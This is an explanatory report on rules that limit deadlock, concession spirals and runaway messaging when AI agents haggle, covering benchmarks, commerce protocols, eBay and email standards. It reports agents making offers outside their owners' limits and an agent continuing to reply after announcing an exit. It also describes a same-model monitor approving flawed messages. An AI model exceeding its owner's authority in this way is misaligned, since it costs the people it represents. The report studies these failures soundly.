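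The role field adds a few tokens to each message and addresses one cause of one-sided concessions. It doesn't check the price, so an agent can correctly describe itself as the customer's representative and still overpay. Shekkizhar and colleagues also tried reminding agents of their roles every few turns, but this made the conversations disorderly.

Another rule makes an agent read its messages before it acts. In *Worse Together*, group food orders that had failed succeeded under this rule. In a haggle, the harness could reject any offer that doesn't refer to the other side's latest one. This would prevent an agent from answering an outdated price, but it would add a step to each turn.

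### A binding right to leave

An explicit exit lets an agent end a hopeless negotiation without using up the remaining rounds. The exit is binding if the harness then stops delivering messages. If the harness keeps delivering them, an agent can announce that it is done and still answer the next message, as Ash did in *Agents of Chaos*.

Agents that can leave a negotiation don't always do so when no deal is possible. One third of the haggles in TERMS-Bench, or 600 per model, have no price that suits both sides. Twelve of the 13 models never made a deal in these cases, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one. But the agent itself recognized the problem and left in only 6% to 100% of these haggles, depending on the model. In the others, the simulated opponent usually walked away or time ran out. If two language models that rarely leave haggled with each other, neither would have such an opponent to end the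 talks.

Some agents misjudge when to walk away. Zhang and colleagues also ran 192 purchases in which the agent resold the goods and had to cover its costs. GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of them, yet lost money on 32.6% of the deals it closed. It missed 80% of the available profit, compared with 29% for Claude Opus 4.6. An exit rule therefore saves messages but can lose a workable deal, especially if the agents can't reopen the haggle.

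The harness could trigger the exit itself when an agent has reached its limit and has no new offer to make. The simple MiCRO program lacks this step.

### Offers that may not be withdrawn

A monotonic concession rule prevents reversed concessions by forbidding buyers to lower their offers and sellers to raise theirs. TERMS-Bench states the rule in its instructions, and its simulated opponents always follow it. If a language model breaks it, the harness lets the offer stand and records the breach.

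Agents can obey the rule and still stall. In the gain model, for example, shrinking concessions never reverse but can still leave a gap. Zhang and colleagues also tested three simple programs that concede a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer. Suppose two copies of one of these programs haggle over the lamp, opening at 100 and 60, with six offers each:

- If they concede 1% each time, they finish 37 apart.
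- If they concede 10%, they finish 15 apart.
- If they concede 30%, they agree at 79.71 on the ninth message.

Against the simulated opponents, even the slowest program closed 92.2% of the possible deals, probably because they keep moving towards their own limits. Conceding slowly didn't lead to better prices either. Counting failed deals as zero, the 1% program got an average of 27% of the bargaining range, and the 30% program got 39%.

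| Negotiator | Possible deals closed | Share of the range, counting failed deals | Haggles with a serious breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 69% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 0.1% |
| Program conceding 30% | 99.9% | 39% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% | 0% |

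All the models worked under the same caps, message types and concession rule. All except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of the possible deals, but their shares of the range differed widely. Doubao closed the most deals but got less from them than Claude Opus 4.6 did.

A ban on withdrawing offers also makes mistakes permanent. If a buyer's agent has a limit of 90 from its owner and types 87 instead of 78, the offer is within the limit and the seller can accept it. In a deal with several terms, the rule can block useful trades, such as a higher price in return for a warranty. The harness could allow those trades by applying the rule to an offer's total value, but it would need data on how much each owner values each term.

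### Detecting polite loops

A repetition detector stops a loop before the cap does. In October 2026, Nakatsu and Wang tested stop rules on "polite loops" in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*. In these loops, every message is fluent, but the other side rejects it and the next message repeats the same approach in new words.

The task was a sales pitch for a meeting, with no haggling over price. Three agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted messages to a scripted research executive at a cryptocurrency fund and voted on which to send. Fixed word patterns determined whether the executive agreed to meet, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only wrote the replies. The researchers ran six configurations five times each. In the last three configurations, the executive set a trap by demanding that the agents sign a document through a suspicious link, which their instructions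 prohibited.

| Configuration | Meetings won | Median model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sales team alone | 0 of 5 | 24 |
| With written rules and a director agent | 1 of 5 | 28 |
| With a monitor agent and a format check as well | 2 of 5 | 32 |
| Trap, stop at deadlock | 0 of 5 | 24 |
| Trap, clear memory, model writes a new message | 5 of 5 | 27 |
| Trap, clear memory, send a fixed message | 5 of 5 | 24 |

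Stop rules limited the cost in every configuration. In the first three, the harness ended a run when there had been at least three rejections in a row and the latest reply showed repetition or growing resistance. Every unsuccessful run ended this way after four messages. The three successful runs all won the meeting with their first message, using 7 or 8 calls.

In the trap configurations, a deadlock detector checked whether the link was in the executive's reply but missing from the agents' last message. It fired in all 15 runs, usually after the third message. The harness then either stopped or cleared the agents' memory and sent one last message.

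The recovery rate of 5 out of 5 is little evidence about haggling, because the researchers wrote both the executive's acceptance rules and the fixed message to match them. Clearing the memory can't have helped, because a fixed message doesn't depend on what the agents remember. In the configuration where a model wrote the last message, a word check rejected all five attempts and the harness sent the fixed message instead, so both successful configurations sent the same text. In a haggle, the equivalent of the acceptance rules is the other side's reservation price, which the harness normally can't access.

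A more useful result for haggling is that a monitor agent had approved four of the five messages that the word check rejected. Nakatsu and Wang argue that a monitor running on the same model as the writer misses the same problems the writer does.

The test also included a detector for repeated wording. It flagged a message when the words it shared with the previous message made up at least 72% of the distinct words in the two combined. It never flagged a message in the 30 runs, although many were polite loops.

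In a haggle, such a detector could mistake a real concession for a repeated offer. "I can do 78, that's my best" and "I can do 79, that's my best" share six of eight distinct words, a similarity of 0.75, so the detector would flag the second message. It would also miss a repeated offer worded differently, because "Would you consider 78?" has a similarity of only 0.1 to the first message. With typed messages, the harness can compare the prices instead, but a ban on repeated prices may push an agent to concede when it has good reason to hold firm.

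### Limits checked outside the model

A program can check every offer and acceptance against the owner's limit before it takes effect. Unlike an instruction in the prompt, this check works even if the model loses track of the limit. Payment standards use spending authorisations in a similar way.

Such a check could prevent some of the serious breaches in TERMS-Bench, which include offers outside an agent's own limit as well as invalid actions. GLM-5.1 got the largest share of the range in the deals it closed (72%), but committed a breach in 1.3% of its haggles. A limit check would have blocked its offers outside the limit without changing the rest.

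The check must cover acceptances as well as offers, and it must return errors only to the agent that caused them. A seller that saw the harness block a bid of 91 but allow 90 would know the buyer's limit. A check on price alone misses concessions on side terms such as delivery and returns.

Checking that an agent stays within its price limit doesn't stop it from giving away the whole bargaining range. When the TERMS-Bench harness can't parse a model's reply, it accepts the opponent's current offer if that offer is no worse than walking away, and otherwise offers the agent's own reservation price. Both moves respect the limit, but a formatting error could cost the owner the entire gain from the deal.

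### Sealed bids

With sealed bids, each side submits one price without seeing the other's, and a fixed rule determines the result. This removes the back-and-forth, so agents can't loop, answer concessions with larger ones or keep chatting.

Albayaydh and Zhao tested an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In theory, the best strategy is to bid one's true value. To prevent late changes, each bidder first submits a coded fingerprint of the bid and then reveals the bid itself. They ran 30 auctions with each of the two Llama models, giving three agents private values such as 40, 65 and 90.

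The agent with the highest value won every time. With Llama 4 Scout, it always bid its true value of 90. With Llama-3.1-8B, it did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Albayaydh and Zhao see this as evidence that a theoretical guarantee of honesty may not hold for a particular model. The inaccurate bids did no harm here, since if the others bid 40 and 65, any bid above 65 wins at a price of 65. A bid of 100 would cause a loss only if a rival bid more than 90.

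An auction needs competing buyers, so agents representing one buyer and one seller could play the sealed-offer game instead. If they wrote down their true limits for the lamp, they would trade at 80 after two messages, but if they shaded their bids as theory recommends, they would miss the deal. With sealed bids, the agents also can't ask about the lamp's condition or look for a better combination of terms.

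### Which rules researchers have tested on pairs

Many experiments use several of these rules at once, but few compare the same haggles with and without a rule.

| Rule | Tests on two haggling agents | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Round cap | In common use, but no known comparison of caps | Sales pitches to a scripted executive |
| Cost of delay | Stated discounting in a supply-chain game | Fee per round with simulated suppliers |
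| Typed messages | Compared with free conversation on two small models | – |
| Stated role | GPT and Claude Sonnet models | – |
| Right to leave | Available in the 25 pairings by Bergemann and colleagues, but not compared | Simulated opponents |
| No withdrawn offers | None known | Simulated opponents |
| Repetition detector | None known | Sales pitches to a scripted executive |
| Limit checked by a program | None known | – |
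| Sealed bids | Used in *Used Car Salesbots?* | Auction with three bidders |
| Reading before acting | None known | Group food orders |

### One haggle under a combined set of rules

No experiment has tested all of these rules together, but the lamp example shows what they would do. The seller's agent asks 100 and the buyer's agent bids 60, with limits of 70 and 90. The harness enforces five rules:

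1. Each message is an offer in whole dollars, an acceptance or an exit, and the last two end the haggle.
2. Each agent may make six offers, including its first.
3. An agent may not repeat or withdraw an offer, so every new one must concede at least $1.
4. A program blocks any offer or acceptance outside the owner's limit.
5. If a new offer would be worse for its sender than the other side's current price, the harness treats it as an acceptance of that price.

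The haggle can last at most 13 messages: twelve offers and a final answer. Rereading them would cost the two agents less than five cents.

| Agents | What happens | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stubborn | They concede $1 at a time, to 95 and 65, and the seller's agent leaves | No deal | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Both seek the midpoint | The seller's agent offers 80 and the buyer's agent accepts | 80 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
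| Over-generous seller | The seller's agent drops to 70 and the buyer's agent accepts | 70 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Both over-generous | Each concession is 1.5 times the last, until the fifth rule ends the haggle | 74 | 4 | 16 | 6 |

The stubborn agents can't loop, but they still fail to reach a deal, because ten concessions of $1 close only a quarter of the $40 gap between them. The rules work better on a small gap. If the agents were stuck at $82 and $78 with offers left, the seller's agent would have to offer $81, the buyer's agent $79, and the seller's agent $80, which the buyer's agent would accept.

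A minimum concession of $4 would bring the stubborn agents together at 80 on the twelfth message. But the opening offers and the size of the concession would then determine the price, which would reward extreme opening offers. If the seller's minimum were 85, its agent could come down to 88, but the next concession would take it below that minimum, even though any price from 85 to 90 would still suit both sides.

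The over-generous pair shows why the fifth rule matters. The seller's agent lowers its price from 100 to 92, the buyer's agent raises its offer from 60 to 72, and the seller's agent then drops to 74. The buyer's agent would next concede 27 and offer 99. The limit check alone would block that offer, but the agent could then offer 90, which would leave its owner with no gain. The fifth rule closes the deal at 74 instead.

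The exit works well when no deal is possible. If the buyer's maximum is 60, its agent reaches that limit with its first bid. After the seller's agent comes down to 99, the buyer's agent can't make a new offer or accept, so it has to leave on the fourth message.

The remaining fault is a poor price within both limits. The midpoint agents would still settle on 80 if the seller's minimum were 50 or 79, and the over-generous seller's agent would sell at whatever minimum its owner had set. The owner could get 78 from this buyer by entering 78 as the limit instead of 70. But that would also block a sale to a buyer who could pay only 75, which would have been worth 5 to the seller.

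## What published commerce protocols require

A rule in one company's harness doesn't bind another company's agent, so the two agents need a shared protocol. The published standards cover how agents find each other, hand over tasks, check out and pay. They have almost no rules about haggling, and they often use "negotiate" in a technical sense, as in Agent2Agent (A2A), where agents "negotiate" whether to exchange text, files or structured data.

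### Agent2Agent closes tasks but not conversations

Google published A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that more than 150 organizations support it. Actual use may be narrower, since *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) counts only 5 of 22 AI firms as users.

The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a client agent, which sends requests, and a server agent, which answers them. Suppose the buyer's agent is the client in the lamp haggle. Its first bid opens a task, a unit of work with its own ID and state. The seller's agent makes a counter-offer and sets the task to "input required" until the next bid arrives. The agents can repeat this exchange any number of times, because the specification sets no message limit and no deadline for a task.

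The specification recommends a timeout of 10 to 30 seconds, but only for each attempt to deliver a notification to the client's web address. A server may also use message IDs to detect duplicates, which helps if a network fault delivers the same bid twice. The check misses an agent stuck in a loop of offering 78, because each new message has a new ID.

A task ends when the server marks it completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The seller's agent can reject a task after talks have begun, so it can leave the negotiation, which sellers' agents couldn't do in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. The buyer's agent can request cancellation, but the specification doesn't guarantee success. According to *Cancel Agent Task*, part of Agno's documentation for its agent software, a "canceled" status confirms the request but doesn't prove that the agent has stopped working. The buyer's agent can also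 stop replying at any time if its developer has given it a reason to.

The server must return an error if the client sends another message to a task that has ended. This would block the thank-you messages after the lamp sale, but only within that task. The client can open a new task in the same conversation, and the sample client that Ghumare describes does so automatically. That client clears the stored task ID when a task ends, so "Great, thank you for confirming!" would start another task. A server can also answer a simple message without creating a task, in which case there is no task to end.

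The specification recommends rate limits but doesn't require them or suggest any numbers. A rate limit slows runaway messaging without ending it. At one message a minute, an agent can still send 1,440 a day.

A2A doesn't guarantee that every message stays in a task's history, and it advises against relying on messages for critical information. Results, such as an agreed price, belong in a separate output called an artifact. If two agents agree on a price of 80 only in conversation, one of them may later have no record of it and start haggling again.

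Developers can add the missing rules through extensions. If a server declares an extension required, the server must refuse clients that don't support it. A marketplace could use this to require typed offers and limit each side to six.

A2A also has a state for tasks that need authorization, which an agent could use to ask its owner for approval. Ghumare explains in the guide's second part that an agent can't assume a credential it received during one interruption covers later messages. For example, if the owner approves a bid of 80 this way, the agent can't treat that as approval to bid 85.

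### What a spending limit can't stop

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It uses digitally signed records of an owner's permission, called mandates, to control what an agent may buy. In version 0.2, a 2026 revision, one mandate covers the purchase and a linked one covers the payment. Both can serve as evidence in a dispute, according to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*.

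If the owner won't be present for the purchase, the process has three steps, which the payments company Eco describes:

1. The owner signs an open mandate that contains the constraints and identifies the agent's key.
2. When the agent has a specific purchase to make, it signs a closed mandate for it.
3. The parties responsible for verification compare the closed mandate with every constraint in the open one.

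DeepLearning.AI's *Agents of Commerce* reports that the constraints in the first version of AP2 included price limits, timing and the item's attributes. In a sample AP2 mandate, the owner wants "cool red shoes", requires that they be refundable and sets an expiry time. Version 0.2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes one of Google's examples, in which an agent monitors a jacket's price and buys the jacket if the price falls below a threshold.

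That works well for a jacket with a public price, because the agent only has to decide whether to buy. In a haggle, the agent also influences the price. Suppose the lamp buyer signs a mandate that sets a $90 limit and expires in an hour.

| What the agents do | What the mandate check does | Result for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on $91 | Blocks the purchase | No loss |
| Reach $90 through a concession spiral | Allows it | No gain |
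| Split the difference at $80 | Allows it | Gains $10, whatever the seller's minimum |
| Repeat $78 and $82 for an hour | Never runs | No lamp, and a computing bill |
| Thank each other after the sale | Has already run | A growing computing bill |

Like any limit check, the mandate allows a poor price within the limit, because it can't tell whether the seller would have taken $71.

A loop never triggers the check because the agents never submit a purchase. The expiry time ends the agent's authority to buy, but the agent can keep sending messages. At ten seconds per message, two agents can exchange 360 messages in an hour. At 200 tokens per message and $3 per million input tokens, rereading the conversation before each new message costs the owners about $39 in total without caching. The lamp sale could have gained them only $20 combined. A separate computing budget would limit this cost, but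 a mandate to buy a lamp doesn't include one.

The buyer's mandate also does not protect the seller. If the seller's agent accepts $60 for the lamp when its owner's minimum is $70, the sale still satisfies the buyer's constraints, so the seller needs a separate check on its own agent.

The buyer's agent should also keep the open mandate private until the price is settled, since showing it would reveal the buyer's maximum.

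An earlier AP2 document lists "support for real-time negotiations between buyer and seller agents", and AP2 still includes price negotiation among the tasks agents are expected to handle. But version 0.2 is a security layer inside a separate commerce protocol, which handles catalogues and checkout changes. Rules about offers would have to go in that protocol or in an A2A extension. Core work on AP2 is due to continue at FIDO, an industry alliance that develops authentication standards.

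### Checkout at the merchant's price

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) avoids haggling by letting the merchant set the price. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published its first version on 29 September 2025. The buyer's agent sends a list of items, and the merchant's server returns a checkout with prices, taxes and delivery options. The agent can change the quantities or the address, then complete or cancel the purchase. The protocol has no field for proposing a lower price. As in AP2, the permission to pay has a maximum amount and an expiry time.

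The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), whose first version Google and its retail partners published on 11 January 2026, also lets the merchant set the price. In UCP, "negotiation" means working out which features both sides' software supports. AP2 recommends UCP for merchants who want to sell through Google's AI Mode and Gemini, and adding AP2 for purchases made while the user is absent. It recommends AP2 for payments between two agents elsewhere.

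Discount codes are the closest thing to haggling in UCP's first version. The buyer's agent can submit a code, and the merchant's server decides whether to apply it. Two agents could haggle over A2A, agree on $80 for a lamp listed at $100, and have the seller's agent issue a single-use code for $20 off. The checkout would follow UCP, but the haggle before it would have no more protection than any other conversation. A buyer's agent could also guess one code after another, so the merchant would need to limit attempts.

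Fixed prices prevent all four patterns, but they also lose some sales. If the lamp costs $95, a buyer with a maximum of $90 leaves without it, even though the seller would have taken $70.

### How eBay limits offers

eBay's Best Offer feature allows haggling but limits how long it can go on. A buyer proposes a price below the listed one, and the seller can accept, decline or make a counter-offer. In the period covered by the study of 25 million haggles that Bergemann and colleagues cite, each side could make at most three offers and had 48 hours to answer each one. The number of offers allowed has varied over time and between categories.

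Under those rules, a haggle could last 12 days if both sides used all their time, but it could include at most six offers, which two agents could make within a minute. Agents always answer, so the cap matters more for them than the expiry time, which matters mostly for people who forget to answer.

The cap also makes the seller's reservation price harder to discover. eBay lets sellers set a price at which the site accepts an offer automatically and another below which it declines. Suppose the lamp's seller sets automatic acceptance at $70. With unlimited offers, a buyer's agent could start at $60, go up by $1 at a time and get the lamp for exactly $70 on its eleventh offer. With only three offers, it has to take bigger steps and may overshoot $70 or run out of offers before reaching it. Few people would bother with eleven offers to save a few dollars, but an agent could easily make them.

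eBay's Best Offer doesn't improve the price within the range. Many users split the difference, which the rules allow. But the listed price caps what a buyer might concede, since anyone can pay it without haggling.

### How email stops automatic replies

Email had runaway messaging long before AI agents did. If two people go on holiday and both switch on automatic replies, a message from one account triggers a reply from the other, which triggers another reply, and so on until one of them returns and switches theirs off.

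The internet standard RFC 3834, which Keith Moore wrote in 2004, gives three main defences:

1. An automatic reply carries a label, "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied", and other responders should not answer a message with such a label.
2. A responder must not reply to a message whose return address is empty, which is how mail systems send delivery failures.
3. A holiday responder should not send the same reply to the same person again for several days, with seven as the recommended default.

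The label works only if the sending program adds it and the receiving program checks for it. The seven-day rule works even if the other side ignores the standard. If a badly written program answers every message, the holiday responder replies once and then stays silent, which ends the loop.

Haggling agents can't adopt the first rule as it stands, because every message they receive is automatic and most need an answer. They could instead label only the messages that need no reply. After the sale, the seller's agent would mark "Confirmed, collection on Friday" as final, and the buyer's harness would store it without calling the model. Haggling agents could also use the third defence. A harness could limit its agent to one closing message per sale, which would end the exchange of thanks even if the other side had no such rule.

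Neither rule would have stopped the nine-day exchange in *Agents of Chaos*, but a cap on the total number of messages would have.

### Which patterns the rules limit

In this table, "loss only" means the pattern can still occur, but the rule limits the resulting loss on price. "Developer" means the rules leave the problem to whoever builds the agent or the marketplace.

| System | Deadlock | Midpoint settlement | Concession spiral | Runaway messaging |
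|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A 1.0 (March 2026) | Developer | Developer | Developer | Limited within a closed task |
| AP2 0.2 (2026) | Developer | Loss only, for the buyer | Loss only, for the buyer | Developer |
| ACP, first version (September 2025) | No haggling | No haggling | No haggling | No haggling |
| UCP, first version (January 2026) | No haggling | No haggling | No haggling | No haggling |
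| eBay Best Offer | Limited | Left to the parties | Loss only, for the buyer | Offers limited |
| RFC 3834 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Limited |

A developer can combine A2A and AP2. Together they let two agents from different companies talk to each other and then verify that the purchase was within the buyer's limit, but they still don't cap the number of rounds in a haggle.

### Norms for an agent that represents someone

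Standards can cap offers and check limits, but they don't specify how hard an agent should push or how much it should trust the other side. The Financial Times reported in October 2026, citing unnamed people, that Anthropic had been asking law firms about this. Anthropic declined to comment. The company wants the firms' advice before it sends its own agents into such negotiations, according to Loupia (2026) in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*.

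Anthropic has explored the idea of a document in which the user confirms the agent's assignment and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares it to a power of attorney. The document could cover what a payment mandate leaves out, such as how many messages to send, when to ask the user and what to do if the other side won't concede.

Anthropic is also considering how to make agents suspicious enough of other agents without making them "paranoid". In a haggle, an agent that trusts too easily may reveal its budget, while one that treats every final price as a bluff may keep asking for a better price until it reaches the round limit.

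A duty to be reasonable could also lead agents to settle at the midpoint between their offers. They may do this if they take "reasonable" to mean an even split but can't see each other's limits.

*Project Swap* offers some evidence on how much an agent gives up by being considerate. Anthropic told half of the 201 employees' agents to be ruthless and the other half to also help everyone else get a book they liked. The ruthless agents did only 0.02 better on a scale from 0 to 1, Colliander reports, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus made about six times as much difference. Considerate agents could give up more when haggling over money, since every dollar one side gains comes from the other.

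If the choice of model matters that much, politeness won't put the two sides on equal terms. Vaccaro, who led the MIT contest, told the Financial Times that strong agents could help people who have never been able to afford a representative. But if the best agents go mainly to those with the most resources, the gap in bargaining power could grow.

Anthropic's researchers point to the rules for human representatives. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their clients. An examiner could set both sides' reservation prices in advance and check whether the agent refuses a deal when no price is acceptable to both, makes the last small concession when one is, and stops writing after the sale.
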